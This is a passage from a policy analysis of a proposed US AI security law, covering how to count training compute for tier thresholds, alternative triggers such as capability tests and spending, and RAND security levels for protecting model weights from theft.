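This full count applies to the higher EU threshold, for models that pose systemic risks. At the lower threshold of 10^23, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the weights, which is easier for a small developer to calculate. A SAFE-AI rule could make the same distinction, using the simpler count for the Tier 2 threshold and the full count for the Tier 1 threshold.

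Reinforcement learning is the hardest case to count. In this stage of training, the model makes many attempts at tasks such as mathematics problems, a program or second model scores them, and the training process adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The Commission's annex on counting does not mention reinforcement learning. Updating the weights clearly counts and training the scoring model clearly does not, but it is less clear whether to count the computation the model uses to produce its attempts. Both the general rule and the Commission's treatment of synthetic data suggest including it. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on only the best ten, the Commission counts the computation used to generate all 100.

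Counting the compute used to generate attempts in reinforcement learning can change a developer's tier. For example, a hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters first trains on 60 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP. In reinforcement learning, it generates 50 trillion tokens of attempts at about two operations per parameter per token, which takes another 2 × 10^25. It then trains on 20 trillion of those tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^25. The total is 1.16 × 10^26, which puts the developer in Tier 1, but leaving out the generation of attempts lowers it to 9.6 × 10^25 and puts the developer in Tier 2. A statute or regulation would have to name reinforcement learning explicitly, or developers near the threshold will each choose the interpretation that suits them.

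**Synthetic data** is text or other material that a model produces for use in training. The Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell that data apart from everything else on the internet. A developer could exploit this by publishing its own synthetic data to keep the compute out of the count. But that would also give the data to competitors, so few developers would do it unless they were very close to a threshold.

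Distillation is a larger gap. A developer can train a huge parent model and then train a smaller one to imitate it. The Commission's rules do not count the parent's training compute toward the smaller model's total, although they do count the compute used to generate private training data with the parent. The smaller model could therefore fall in Tier 2 while having much of the ability of a Tier 1 parent.

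**Failed runs** add nothing to the finished model, so the general rule lets a developer leave out their compute. But an abandoned run may leave behind weights, which matter for a security law. If a developer spends 2 × 10^26 FLOP on a model and then decides not to release it, a thief can still use the weights. The regulator should register those weights as a separate model until the developer deletes them. This is less of a concern under EU law, where duties depend on a company placing a model on the market.

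**Fine-tuning another company's model** is treated in ways that reflect a deeper difference between the EU's aims and SAFE-AI's. The Commission holds a company responsible for a model it modifies only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. A company that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a third of the relevant EU threshold instead. The Commission's reasoning is that a modification this large probably changes what the model can do, so the original developer's documents and risk assessment no longer describe it well.

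The Commission's one-third threshold is a sensible way to divide paperwork, but it is a poor basis for deciding who must protect model weights. A third of Grok 3's estimated training compute is about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. A company with a licensed copy of a model trained with that much compute could add 10^26 FLOP of its own training and still fall below the threshold. Even without further training, its copy would be as valuable to a thief as the original.

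A security rule should therefore start from who holds the weights. A company that has a private copy of a Tier 1 model should protect it as Tier 1, however little the company has changed it. If the company fine-tunes the model through an online service and never receives the weights, the duty should stay with the company that runs the service. The guidelines touch on this when they say that control over the weights may help determine who modified the model. If anyone can already download the original model, it would make more sense to count only the compute the company has added.

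### Before or after training

SAFE-AI requires developers to register their training runs but sets no date for doing so. If duties began only when a model was finished, the developer might already have spent months training it on poorly protected machines. Developers also save copies of the weights during training, which a thief could steal before the run ends. In the earlier example, the cluster passed 10^26 FLOP after 29 days, which is hardly enough time to redesign a data centre's security.

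The Commission asks developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold for systemic risk, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it calculated the estimate. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute use and notify the Commission if the total later exceeds the threshold, or if it becomes clear that it will.

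Monitoring continues after release. The guidelines treat all later training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a series of updates can move a model up a tier. This prevents a developer from splitting one large training effort into several smaller "models". It also means an update to a product a company has sold for a year could put the company in Tier 1.

A SAFE-AI rule could adopt the same timetable but would need to add a deadline for security, because notifying the regulator within two weeks that a large run is coming does not protect the weights. The simplest approach would be to require Tier 1 protection from the first day of any run that the developer expects to exceed 10^26 FLOP. A developer that reached the threshold unexpectedly could have a short grace period. A long one would reward developers for underestimating their compute.

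### Checking the figure

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which keep records of how many chips each customer used and for how long. These records give an upper limit on how much training took place, but not the exact amount, because the customer may have used some of the chips to answer users' questions and the cloud company may not know how efficiently the rest ran. An H100 running at its full 16-bit speed would need about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. A developer that had rented only 10 million chip-hours could not have reached Tier 1 on those chips, even if it had used 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast.

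The check works only if the regulator knows about every supplier. A developer could divide a project among several cloud companies, each of which would see only its own part. SAFE-AI calls for developers to state the sources of their compute, but a dishonest developer might leave one out. One remedy is to make data centres report large jobs, so that the regulator can look for training runs that no developer has registered.

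Belfield also describes a more technical proposal in which an auditor would send a cryptographic challenge, a small calculation with a time limit, to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was doing, which would protect the developer's secrets.

Outside records help least with developers that own their data centres, including Google and xAI, because there is no independent supplier to ask. A regulator would have to rely on the company's own usage reports and send inspectors to check those reports against the chips on site.

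## Correcting the tiers where compute misjudges risk

An accurate compute figure can still put a model in the wrong tier, because training compute is a useful guide to danger only while more of it reliably produces a more capable model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that compute worked this way for several years because scaling laws (the regular relationships between training resources and performance) roughly predicted what a training run would produce, and the chips and energy it needed were scarce enough for a regulator to track. Developers have since found other ways to improve their models, some of which a FLOP count does not measure.

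### More capability for the same compute

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best-known example. Each earlier GPT generation was roughly a hundred times larger than the last. If that trend had continued, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, including coding.

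The saving came from post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. Until about September 2024, most developers of language models used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods of training models to reason then made post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's example, a model that takes $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched, using the new methods, with only $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

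If compute falls in proportion to cost, a model that once took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train would take about 2.2 × 10^25. Its developer would drop from SAFE-AI's Tier 1 to Tier 2, although the model would be just as capable. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough figure based on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

Like GPT-5, most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Three times GPT-4's estimated total is 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so SAFE-AI would have put most of them in its middle tier. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's compute, but it didn't clearly outperform rivals' best models.

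This gap may be temporary. According to one estimate cited by Epoch AI, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would catch up in eight months, and each further increase would then be expensive. In September 2025 Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5. If frontier models start using more compute again, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP will cover more of them, but it will also cover models that are no longer near the frontier.

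Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, shows how far a model can be from the top tier. It has 49 billion active parameters. By the 6*ND* estimate, it would reach 10^26 FLOP only after training on about 340 trillion tokens:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 49 × 10^9) ≈ 3.4 × 10^14.

That is more than nine times the 36 trillion tokens used for the most heavily trained small model in the previous section. Training Mistral Large 4 on 36 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Post-training and synthetic data would then have to account for nearly 90 per cent of its total compute to put it in Tier 1. The model is therefore almost certainly in Tier 2, but a regulator can't determine from this calculation whether it is dangerous enough to belong in Tier 1.

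### Compute used after training

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more compute during inference, when the model runs, and this compute isn't included in the training count. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, which works through a problem before answering and does better on many tasks when it has more time.

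The smaller models released with it are harder to cover with a compute threshold. o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and its successor, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects within months. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that either mini model took 10^26 FLOP to train. They also ask whether dozens or hundreds of mini models working together are less dangerous than one large model. The existing rules that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares all rely on training compute, and none imposes a duty tied to inference.

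Adding inference to the count would not solve the problem. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10^11 FLOP to generate each token, so it would reach 10^26 FLOP after a quadrillion tokens. A harmless chatbot could pass that threshold because it is popular, while a dangerous model kept inside a laboratory might stay below it.

Heavy inference requirements offer some protection against theft, because anyone who steals the weights of a model that relies on long reasoning also needs enough chips to run it. That could hold back a criminal gang, but it would do little to stop a state with its own data centres.

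### Small and narrow models

Distilling a large model into a smaller one weakens the link between training compute and capability more directly. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) observes that a distilled model can keep much of the larger model's performance, and that the extra training needed to make good use of inference can take very little compute. *Beyond Training* lists other ways the researchers Pistillo and Villalobos identified to build a frontier-level model below a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller pre-trained model, reuse parts of existing models or expand an existing model.

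One answer is to count the larger model's training compute as well. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends this, along with counting discarded branches of development, because leaving them out would let developers game the total. Including the larger model's compute would close the loophole within a single company. But a start-up that distils a competitor's model through an online service may not know how much compute was used to train that model. The rule could also put a hobbyist's small model in Tier 1 because it learned from a much larger one.

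SAFE-AI covers only general-purpose models, so it would not cover a narrow model, such as one built solely to design proteins, however dangerous it was. Even if the law did cover narrow models, compute would be a poor guide to their risk. Bommasani and colleagues point out that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts of compute, and nobody has established how much a dangerous narrow model would need.

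Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a related danger. Suppose a company has a powerful model that can carry out complex tasks but was not trained on the company's secret data about biological threats, and a much weaker model that was. Each is fairly safe alone, but together they could be dangerous. A thief would want both, and the tiers might give the weaker one less protection. A legislature could set a lower compute threshold for models trained on hazardous biological data, or protect all such models regardless of compute.

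### Moving the threshold

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds "should not be used alone". Besides the problems above, they note that training compute does not measure how widely people use a model. They also want regulators to be able to change the threshold's value or replace compute with another measure. More than 60 people and organisations commented on their draft. Many called for thresholds that can change, but commenters disagreed about how useful compute is.

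The smallest reform would keep the compute threshold but revise it on a schedule. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) takes this approach for now, with reviews on a fixed cycle, followed later by a definition based on capability. It is hard to decide whether to raise or lower the threshold. The compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which is a reason to raise it, but better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which favors lowering it.

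The two aims soon require very different thresholds. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a regulator would need a threshold of about 1.1 × 10^25 to keep covering every model as capable as today's 10^26 models, while one that wanted to cover only the largest training runs would need about 1.6 × 10^27, which is 144 times as high.

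A law meant to prevent the theft of model weights has good reason to raise its compute threshold as frontier models advance. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concluded that frontier capabilities are likely to be widely available and unrestricted in less than a year. After that, guarding the older weights achieves little. This reasoning fails if the open models lack the dangerous capabilities, for instance because their developers filtered biology out of the training data. A regulator should therefore check what the open models can do before it raises the threshold.

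If the threshold never moves, the top tier will grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 45 and 148 models will exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 will exceed 10^25. Both ranges are 90 per cent confidence intervals. A relative threshold would avoid this growth. The paper also forecasts that about 15 models a year will use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model at the time of their release, and about seven will use at least a third.

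A relative threshold makes one company's duties depend on another's training runs. Suppose the largest model took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the threshold is a tenth of that. A developer whose model took 7 × 10^25 FLOP is in the top tier. If a competitor then trains a model with 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 10^26 and the developer drops out, even though its weights are as dangerous as before and the competitor's model may perform worse than expected. Fixing each model's tier at release would prevent this, although the developer might not know the tier when training began.

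The European Union's experience suggests that a power to revise is not enough. The Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP without new legislation. By July 2025, France and Germany were pressing it to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold in the following months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). An American statute could set a date by which SAFE-AI's board must either change the threshold or publish its reasons for keeping it.

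LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on the California draft, acknowledges that an agency given this power might extend a law far beyond what legislators intended, or might lack the knowledge to update it well. LawAI recommends regular reviews, fixed procedures and consistent timelines. These would limit overreach but wouldn't give the agency the expertise it lacked.

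### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A capability trigger would put a developer in the top tier if its model could, for example, substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. This kind of trigger is closest to what legislators care about, and it works for distilled models and models that rely on inference compute. Bommasani and colleagues find such triggers promising but ask which evaluations are trustworthy enough to carry legal consequences.

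Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the more basic objection that a developer has a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding one brings expensive duties. The public still depends heavily on developers' research to learn what their models can do, so a law that discouraged this research could leave everyone less informed.

The test should be compulsory for every model above a modest compute threshold, and the government or an independent laboratory should carry it out. A developer could then no longer avoid the duties by not testing its models. It could still discourage its staff from studying dangers that the official test omits, so the law should not penalise a company more heavily for reporting a new danger than for missing it.

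The test should also allow as much inference as the attackers in question could run. A model that fails a task in one minute may complete it in an hour, so a one-minute test could leave the model too weakly protected, given what a well-equipped thief could do with it.

A developer can test unfinished versions of a model, but Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that its capabilities may be hard or even impossible to determine during training. A capability trigger therefore needs a separate rule for how well to protect the weights before test results are available.

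### Designation by a regulator

A statute could also let a regulator name particular models or developers, as the EU's AI Act does alongside its compute threshold. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the regulator can consider a model's size, training data, cost, energy use, test results and reach, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the regulator to a risky model that the numerical thresholds miss.

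Designation is the most direct way to deal with a model like o1-mini, which was small but unusually capable. A rebuttal mechanism would let developers contest a classification, and Bertuzzi reported that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported combining one with a revised EU threshold. SAFE-AI includes neither designation nor rebuttal, so its board could move a threshold but could not correct the classification of an individual model.

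The drawback of giving a regulator this discretion is that developers can't predict its decisions as reliably as they can calculate their compute. Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which proposes compulsory reviews before release, warns that politicised decisions could let more dangerous models reach the market. American courts have also become less willing to accept an agency's broad reading of its own powers. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses two of the reasons. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an unclear statute, and under the "major questions" doctrine they expect clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. A designation power would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if the statute listed the criteria and required written reasons.

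### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would sort companies instead of models. In their sample text, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They say the figure is only an illustration.

Their first argument is that companies change more slowly than models. Legislators can track a company's spending even if they can't keep up with training methods. For example, Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of OpenAI's projections, that the company's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. In the same period, the compute for its flagship model's final training run probably fell. A compute threshold could have moved OpenAI down a tier, but a $1 billion spending threshold would have covered it in both years.

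The second argument is particularly relevant to security because much of what a developer must protect isn't part of any particular model. A foreign intelligence service might steal a new training method and use it to build its own models, or a badly vetted employee might sabotage a safety system. Rules that apply only to certain models could miss both. Rules for the whole company would also avoid the question of when an updated model becomes a new one.

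Finally, a high spending threshold spares small companies and lets the regulator concentrate on a few large ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where the law often bases duties on an institution's size because financial products change quickly. A company could try to stay under the threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one. With so few companies at the frontier, this would also be easy to notice.

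The main objection to company-based rules is that a small company can build a dangerous model. DeepSeek is the usual example, and distillation makes building such a model easier. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules may be inadequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, and admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They argue that the largest developers would still need special rules, because new dangers would probably appear at those companies first. That is a good reason to have company-based rules, but not to rely on them alone.

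The opposite objection is that a large company may build nothing dangerous. How serious this is depends on how size is measured. A threshold based on AI research spending, unlike one based on headcount, would leave out a huge retailer that was only experimenting with AI, but it would still include a company that spent $1 billion on many mediocre models.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups that would benefit, prefers thresholds based on revenue. Its *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* argues that measures of development can't separate small companies from large ones, because both are trying to build successful models, while revenue shows who can afford to comply. Revenue is a reasonable way to decide who can pay for security but a poor way to decide whose model weights need it, because a laboratory can hold a very capable model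 for years before it sells anything.

Small changes in wording matter as much as the choice of measure. CNA reported that in May 2026 ARI proposed requirements for companies that spend at least $100 million a year on compute to train frontier models *or* earn at least $500 million a year from AI. ARI's August blueprint covers only developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP *and* spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company that earned $600 million from products built on other developers' models would meet the May test but not the August one.

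The triggers compare as follows:

| Trigger | Known before training? | Who it may wrongly include | Who it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Yes | Developers of large but ordinary models | Developers of efficient or distilled models |
| Compute relative to the largest model | Roughly | Developers of large but ordinary models | Developers of dangerous models well behind the frontier |
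| Capability test | No | Developers whose models do well in tests but give little real help | Developers whose models had a poor test or none |
| Designation | Sometimes | Developers that the regulator misjudges | Developers that the regulator doesn't know about |
| AI research spending | Yes | Big spenders without a dangerous model | Small companies with a dangerous model |
| AI revenue | Yes | Sellers of products built on others' models | Laboratories with nothing to sell yet |

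### A combined rule and three developers

Each trigger fails in different cases, so a legislature could use compute as an easy first filter and then look at capability or company size. Three hypothetical developers show what this would change.

Alder is a leading laboratory that spends $4 billion a year on AI research. Its newest model took only 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, but it can give serious help with cyberattacks. Birch is a start-up with 40 employees and a budget of $80 million. It used 5 × 10^24 FLOP to distill a competitor's model into a smaller one, then trained that model further on virology data. The resulting model could help someone make a biological weapon. Cedar is a retail group that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI research, including $300 million on training. It used 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a general-purpose model for customer service and product videos, and the model shows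 no dangerous capabilities in good tests.

Ideally, Alder and Birch would be in the top tier and Cedar would not:

| Rule for the top tier | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^26 FLOP | Missed | Missed | Wrongly included |
| Above $1 billion a year on AI research | Included | Missed | Wrongly included |
| ARI's August rule | Missed | Missed | Wrongly included |
| Above 10^25 FLOP, then above $1 billion a year on AI research | Included | Missed | Wrongly included |
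| Above 10^25 FLOP, then a capability test | Included | Missed | Rightly left out |
| Above 10^24 FLOP, then a capability test | Included | Included | Rightly left out |

These cases are deliberately difficult. Every rule in the table would cover a laboratory with a huge budget, a huge training run and a dangerous model. The cases show that adding a condition can't bring in a developer that the first condition has excluded. ARI's rule keeps the burden off small companies by requiring both compute and spending, so it misses Alder, which spends far more than $100 million but doesn't meet the compute condition.

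Lowering the filter to 10^24 FLOP is the only change in the table that catches Birch. It would be expensive because every model above the filter would need a test, and hundreds of models may exceed even 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Counting the compute of the model that Birch distilled would also catch it, if Birch knew the figure. Otherwise the best hope is an alert from a researcher or customer, followed by designation. By then Birch may have held the weights for months with little protection.

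The capability test gives the best results for Alder and Cedar, but it comes too late to protect a model during training. Spending is known beforehand, so a workable rule could require top-tier security from the first day of training for any developer above both the 10^25 compute filter and the spending threshold, then use the test to correct the developer's tier. Alder would be protected throughout. Cedar would pay for several months of security it didn't need before moving down a tier. A smaller company above the compute filter but below the spending threshold would enter the top tier only if its finished model failed the test, so its weights would be less secure during training.

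## Writing the security requirements for each tier

The security requirements for each tier need to be specific enough for engineers to implement and inspectors to check, and an order to "keep the weights secure" is too vague for either. To write them, a regulator can start from RAND's classes of attacker, work out how each class could reach the weights, and choose controls that would stop those attacks.

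### Five attackers and 38 routes

RAND defines each class of attacker by the people, time and money behind a single operation:

| Attacker | Level meant to stop it | People | Time | Budget | Starting advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | SL1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | None |
| Professional opportunist | SL2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure |
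| Crime syndicate or insider | SL3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | $1 million | Major infrastructure; an insider has less money but already has access |
| Standard state operation | SL4 | 100, including spies and break-in specialists | A year | $10 million | Legal cover, intercepted communications |
| Top-priority state operation | SL5 | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

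The last two rows can describe the same country. The most capable states can run more than 100 standard operations a year, but they give top priority to only a handful. Whether SL4 is enough therefore depends on both the state and how badly it wants the model.

RAND lists 38 ways to obtain a model's weights and sorts them into nine groups. They range from familiar methods, such as using stolen passwords or exploiting out-of-date software, to rarer ones, such as reading a computer's stray electromagnetic signals, corrupting a supplier, or staging an armed break-in. Five are specific to AI. In two of those, a customer tries to reconstruct the model, or train an imitation of it, from its answers, without breaking into any system.

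Experts scored each class of attacker's chance of succeeding by each route against an average technology company with SL1 defences, from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). RAND generally placed the defence against a route at the lowest level meant to stop attackers who scored above 1. For example, bribing or persuading an employee scores 1 for amateurs and opportunists but 4 for crime syndicates, so the defences begin at SL3. Training a spy to win a job at the company scores 1 for syndicates and 3 for a standard state operation, so by the same rule the defences belong at SL4.

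The rule applies to one attempt at a time, but attackers can try again. If each of five independent attempts has a 20 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67 per cent. The scores are also rough averages of opinion. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely over break-ins, suppliers and spies. Many of those with a national security background said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The scores are good enough to decide which defences to add first, but a statute should not treat them as measured probabilities.

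### What SL3, SL4 and SL5 require

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. RAND's main additions at the upper three are:

| Area | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing weights | A few centrally managed locations, on machines with no less-secure uses | A physically separate setup with a few controlled connections | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof devices that run the model but cannot release its weights |
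| Access | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them; two people approve sensitive code | Single-purpose hardware at every outside connection; a delay of at least 24 hours on code changes | Nobody works on the system alone |
| Outbound data | Limits on some connections, for example 1 per cent of the weights' size a year | Hardware limits on all connections, for example 5 per cent a year in total | At most 50 gigabytes (GB) a month from the isolated network, by any means |
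| Staff | Background checks, with repeat screening every six months for sensitive roles | Vetting modelled on the programme for nuclear weapons personnel | Bodyguards and counterintelligence support for key people |
| Hardware and suppliers | Reputable manufacturers; suppliers with access match the developer's own security | Source-code audits of all hardware | In-house products or those of exceptionally trusted suppliers |
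| Testing | An elite outside team with employee logins and design documents | Continual attempts to smuggle the weights out | A permanent team searching for unknown flaws |
| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

An independent layer is a defence that should hold even if all the others have failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and the whole system fails the test if they break any one of them. Higher levels require more layers because state attackers collect "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker has not yet found, and any single layer may contain one.

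The access rules at SL3 are unusually specific. No more than 100 people may run their own code on the weights under an output limit, no more than 50 may work with them freely in an isolated room, and no more than 20 may make copies. Some experts thought the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens. Others thought this was unnecessary or unworkable. A regulator who copied the SL3 figures into law would be taking a side in an unsettled dispute.

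Limits on outbound data look like the most promising requirement to put in a rule, since an inspector can measure them. They work because the weights are so large, but the details need care because a thief can compress the weights. If a 1-terabyte (1,000 GB) model stores each weight as a 16-bit number, a thief could keep only 4 bits of each and still have a model that works fairly well, so they would need to take only 250 GB. Under the SL4 limit of 5 per cent a year, or 50 GB, that would take five years.

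Some of RAND's examples are inconsistent, however. For SL3, RAND suggests capping total output at 1 per cent of the weights' size a year, which is 10 GB here. It also suggests allowing up to 50 approved researchers to have accounts with a limit of 1 GB a month each. Together those accounts could send out 600 GB a year, so an attacker who controlled all of them would have the compressed copy in five months. The SL5 ceiling of 50 GB a month allows the same total, although several people would have to review and approve each release. A regulation should cap the total across all users and express it as a share of the smallest useful copy. RAND advises assuming that this copy is at most a tenth of the full size, in which case the 5 per cent limit would protect the 1-terabyte model for only two years.

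The experts also disagreed about whether such limits are worthwhile. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

### A bribed engineer

A recruiter for a foreign intelligence service could offer money to an engineer who fine-tunes this 1-terabyte model in exchange for a copy of the weights, without revealing who the recruiter works for. RAND points out that recruiters can pose as anyone and choose a story to suit the target, so an engineer who thinks AI companies are too secretive might be approached by a supposed campaigner for openness.

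At SL2 the theft would probably succeed. The weights are on encrypted servers and the engineer logs in with a physical security key, but neither control stops someone with legitimate access, which the whole development team has. Regular searches for stray copies might catch a careless thief. Otherwise the company has only a log of who opened the files, which it may not read until after the copy has gone. SL2 does not limit how much data an authorised user can send out, and RAND states that this level does not cover insiders.

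At SL3 the engineer can no longer open the weights file. Fine-tuning goes through software that accepts training material and returns only the results the work requires, which prevents the theft. The engineer could try to rewrite this software to release the weights, but a second person has to approve any change. Even if the engineer had permission to run other code on the weights, sending out the compressed copy would take almost 21 years with an allowance of 1 GB a month.

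The intelligence service therefore needs another accomplice, or a way into a colleague's computer to approve the change overnight. SL4 guards against both by making any change to the interface wait at least a day, so other colleagues have time to notice and block it. If the change gets through anyway, the hardware still limits how fast the new code can send data, for instance through a low-capacity cable. The accomplices cannot carry out the drives either, because no two people can enter the area without further approval.

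A larger conspiracy might still work. Developers sometimes have to copy a model to a new data centre, and an intelligence service that had recruited everyone who approves such copies, including a senior executive, could have a copy made for itself. That would take much longer and be much riskier than paying one engineer, and it is closer to the kind of attack SL5 is meant to stop.

### Prescriptive and outcome-based rules

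A legislature could write a rule for this engineer's case in two ways. A prescriptive rule would require the developer to install hardware that limits outbound data to 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. An outcome-based rule would require the developer to ensure that a bribed employee could not copy the weights, but would let it choose how.

The prescriptive version is easier to follow and inspect, because a developer knows what to buy and an inspector can look at the cable. But the rule depends on facts that may change. RAND concedes that limits on output may stop working if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities. Under a ceiling of 50 GB a month, for example, a thief could copy out a 40 GB model within a month. A developer can also comply with every item on a list and remain exposed to a threat the list omits, such as a dishonest supplier when the list covers only hackers.

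An outcome-based rule can still work after those changes. Under the federal programme for chemical plants, which Mitch and colleagues studied, officials worked with each plant on its security plan, and a plant that could not meet a requirement in the usual way could propose an alternative. AI developers also differ from one another, and one may rent space in a shared data centre while another builds its own.

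Compliance with outcome-based rules is hard to prove. A known theft shows that a developer failed, but the lack of one shows little, since a skilled spy can steal a model without being detected. Testing the outcome directly would be very expensive. To reproduce the attacker that SL4 is meant to stop, a regulator would have to give 100 specialists a year and a budget of $10 million for each developer. For SL5, it could need 1,000 people and $1 billion. Testers can save most of that effort by starting with an employee's login and the system's design documents, as RAND recommends from SL3 upwards. This shows what an attacker could do from inside the system, but not how hard it is to get inside.

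SAFE-AI would have the institute write a baseline of prescriptive controls for every covered developer and add outcome-based standards for defending against sophisticated state attackers. Developers in the top two tiers would base their security plans on an assessment of the weaknesses in their systems, staff practices and suppliers.

This division makes sense in principle. An agency could prescribe the SL1 and SL2 measures with some confidence, because RAND's experts largely agreed on them. At SL4 and SL5, where they did not, it is safer to set the goal and let developers look for the best method. Whether this combination works depends on the level at which the baseline ends.

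### Testing SAFE-AI's wording

An SL3 baseline, which Mitch and colleagues offer as an example, would be as unrealistic for small companies in Tier 3 as for hobbyists. SL3 requires a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5 per cent of staff if that is more. A start-up with 12 employees would have to hire twice that many security specialists, at least one of them with direct experience of attackers at the level of a capable state. It would also have to sweep its premises for intruders, perhaps every hour, and pay an elite team to test its defences by attacking them.

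The text has the opposite problem at the top of the scale, where its standard is too weak. The plan's sample outcome is that developers should prevent sophisticated state attackers from accessing, stealing or tampering with model weights, and a footnote ties such standards to SL3 and SL4. But if every developer already meets SL3 under the baseline, SL3 adds nothing for Tier 1. SL4 covers only standard state operations, and a top-priority operation could well target a leading model's weights.

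A developer could therefore satisfy the footnote by implementing everything in SL4, yet still break the rule if a top-priority operation stole its weights. A court would need to know whether the footnote or the rule was the standard before fining anyone.

One fix is to specify the attacker in the rule. A regulation could require a Tier 1 developer to show that 100 skilled attackers with $10 million, a year and the help of one bribed employee would probably fail to copy or alter its weights. This gives the developer a specific threat to design against, and requires only that the attack would probably fail because no defence is certain.

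The baseline needs a different repair, which is to give each tier its own level. A workable schedule might be:

| Tier | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 3 | Registration and a few SL1 measures, such as two-step login | No change |
| Tier 2 | SL2 | SL3 for models that show dangerous capabilities |
| Tier 1 | SL3 | SL4 by a fixed date, with early preparation for SL5 |

The delay for Tier 1 follows RAND's advice that an organisation should generally make one level work well before investing in the next. The exception is anything that takes years to build, which a developer in a hurry should start at once. During the delay, the most capable models have no guaranteed protection against states. Requiring SL4 from the first day would put every Tier 1 developer in breach immediately without closing that gap, because a developer cannot redesign its data centres overnight.

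### Where existing standards run out

Mitch and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) were reportedly developing the standards that SAFE-AI's baseline would need.

A regulator can write many of the requirements now, because much of the work of protecting model weights is ordinary computer security. RAND defines SL3 partly by NIST's rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified government information. SL4 adds the controls that FedRAMP, the government's cloud security programme, requires for its most sensitive unclassified systems, and SL5 adds protection equal to that for Top Secret intelligence. The regulator could adopt the relevant parts of these documents for passwords, software updates, visitor records and much else.

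The gaps are in work specific to AI. Researchers need to experiment on weights without being able to copy them, but popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives the user the whole weight file, which breaks the SL3 rules. Widely used machine-learning platforms would probably fail the strict software review at SL4 because they rely on so many outside components. Developers would have to put great effort into securing these platforms or build their own.

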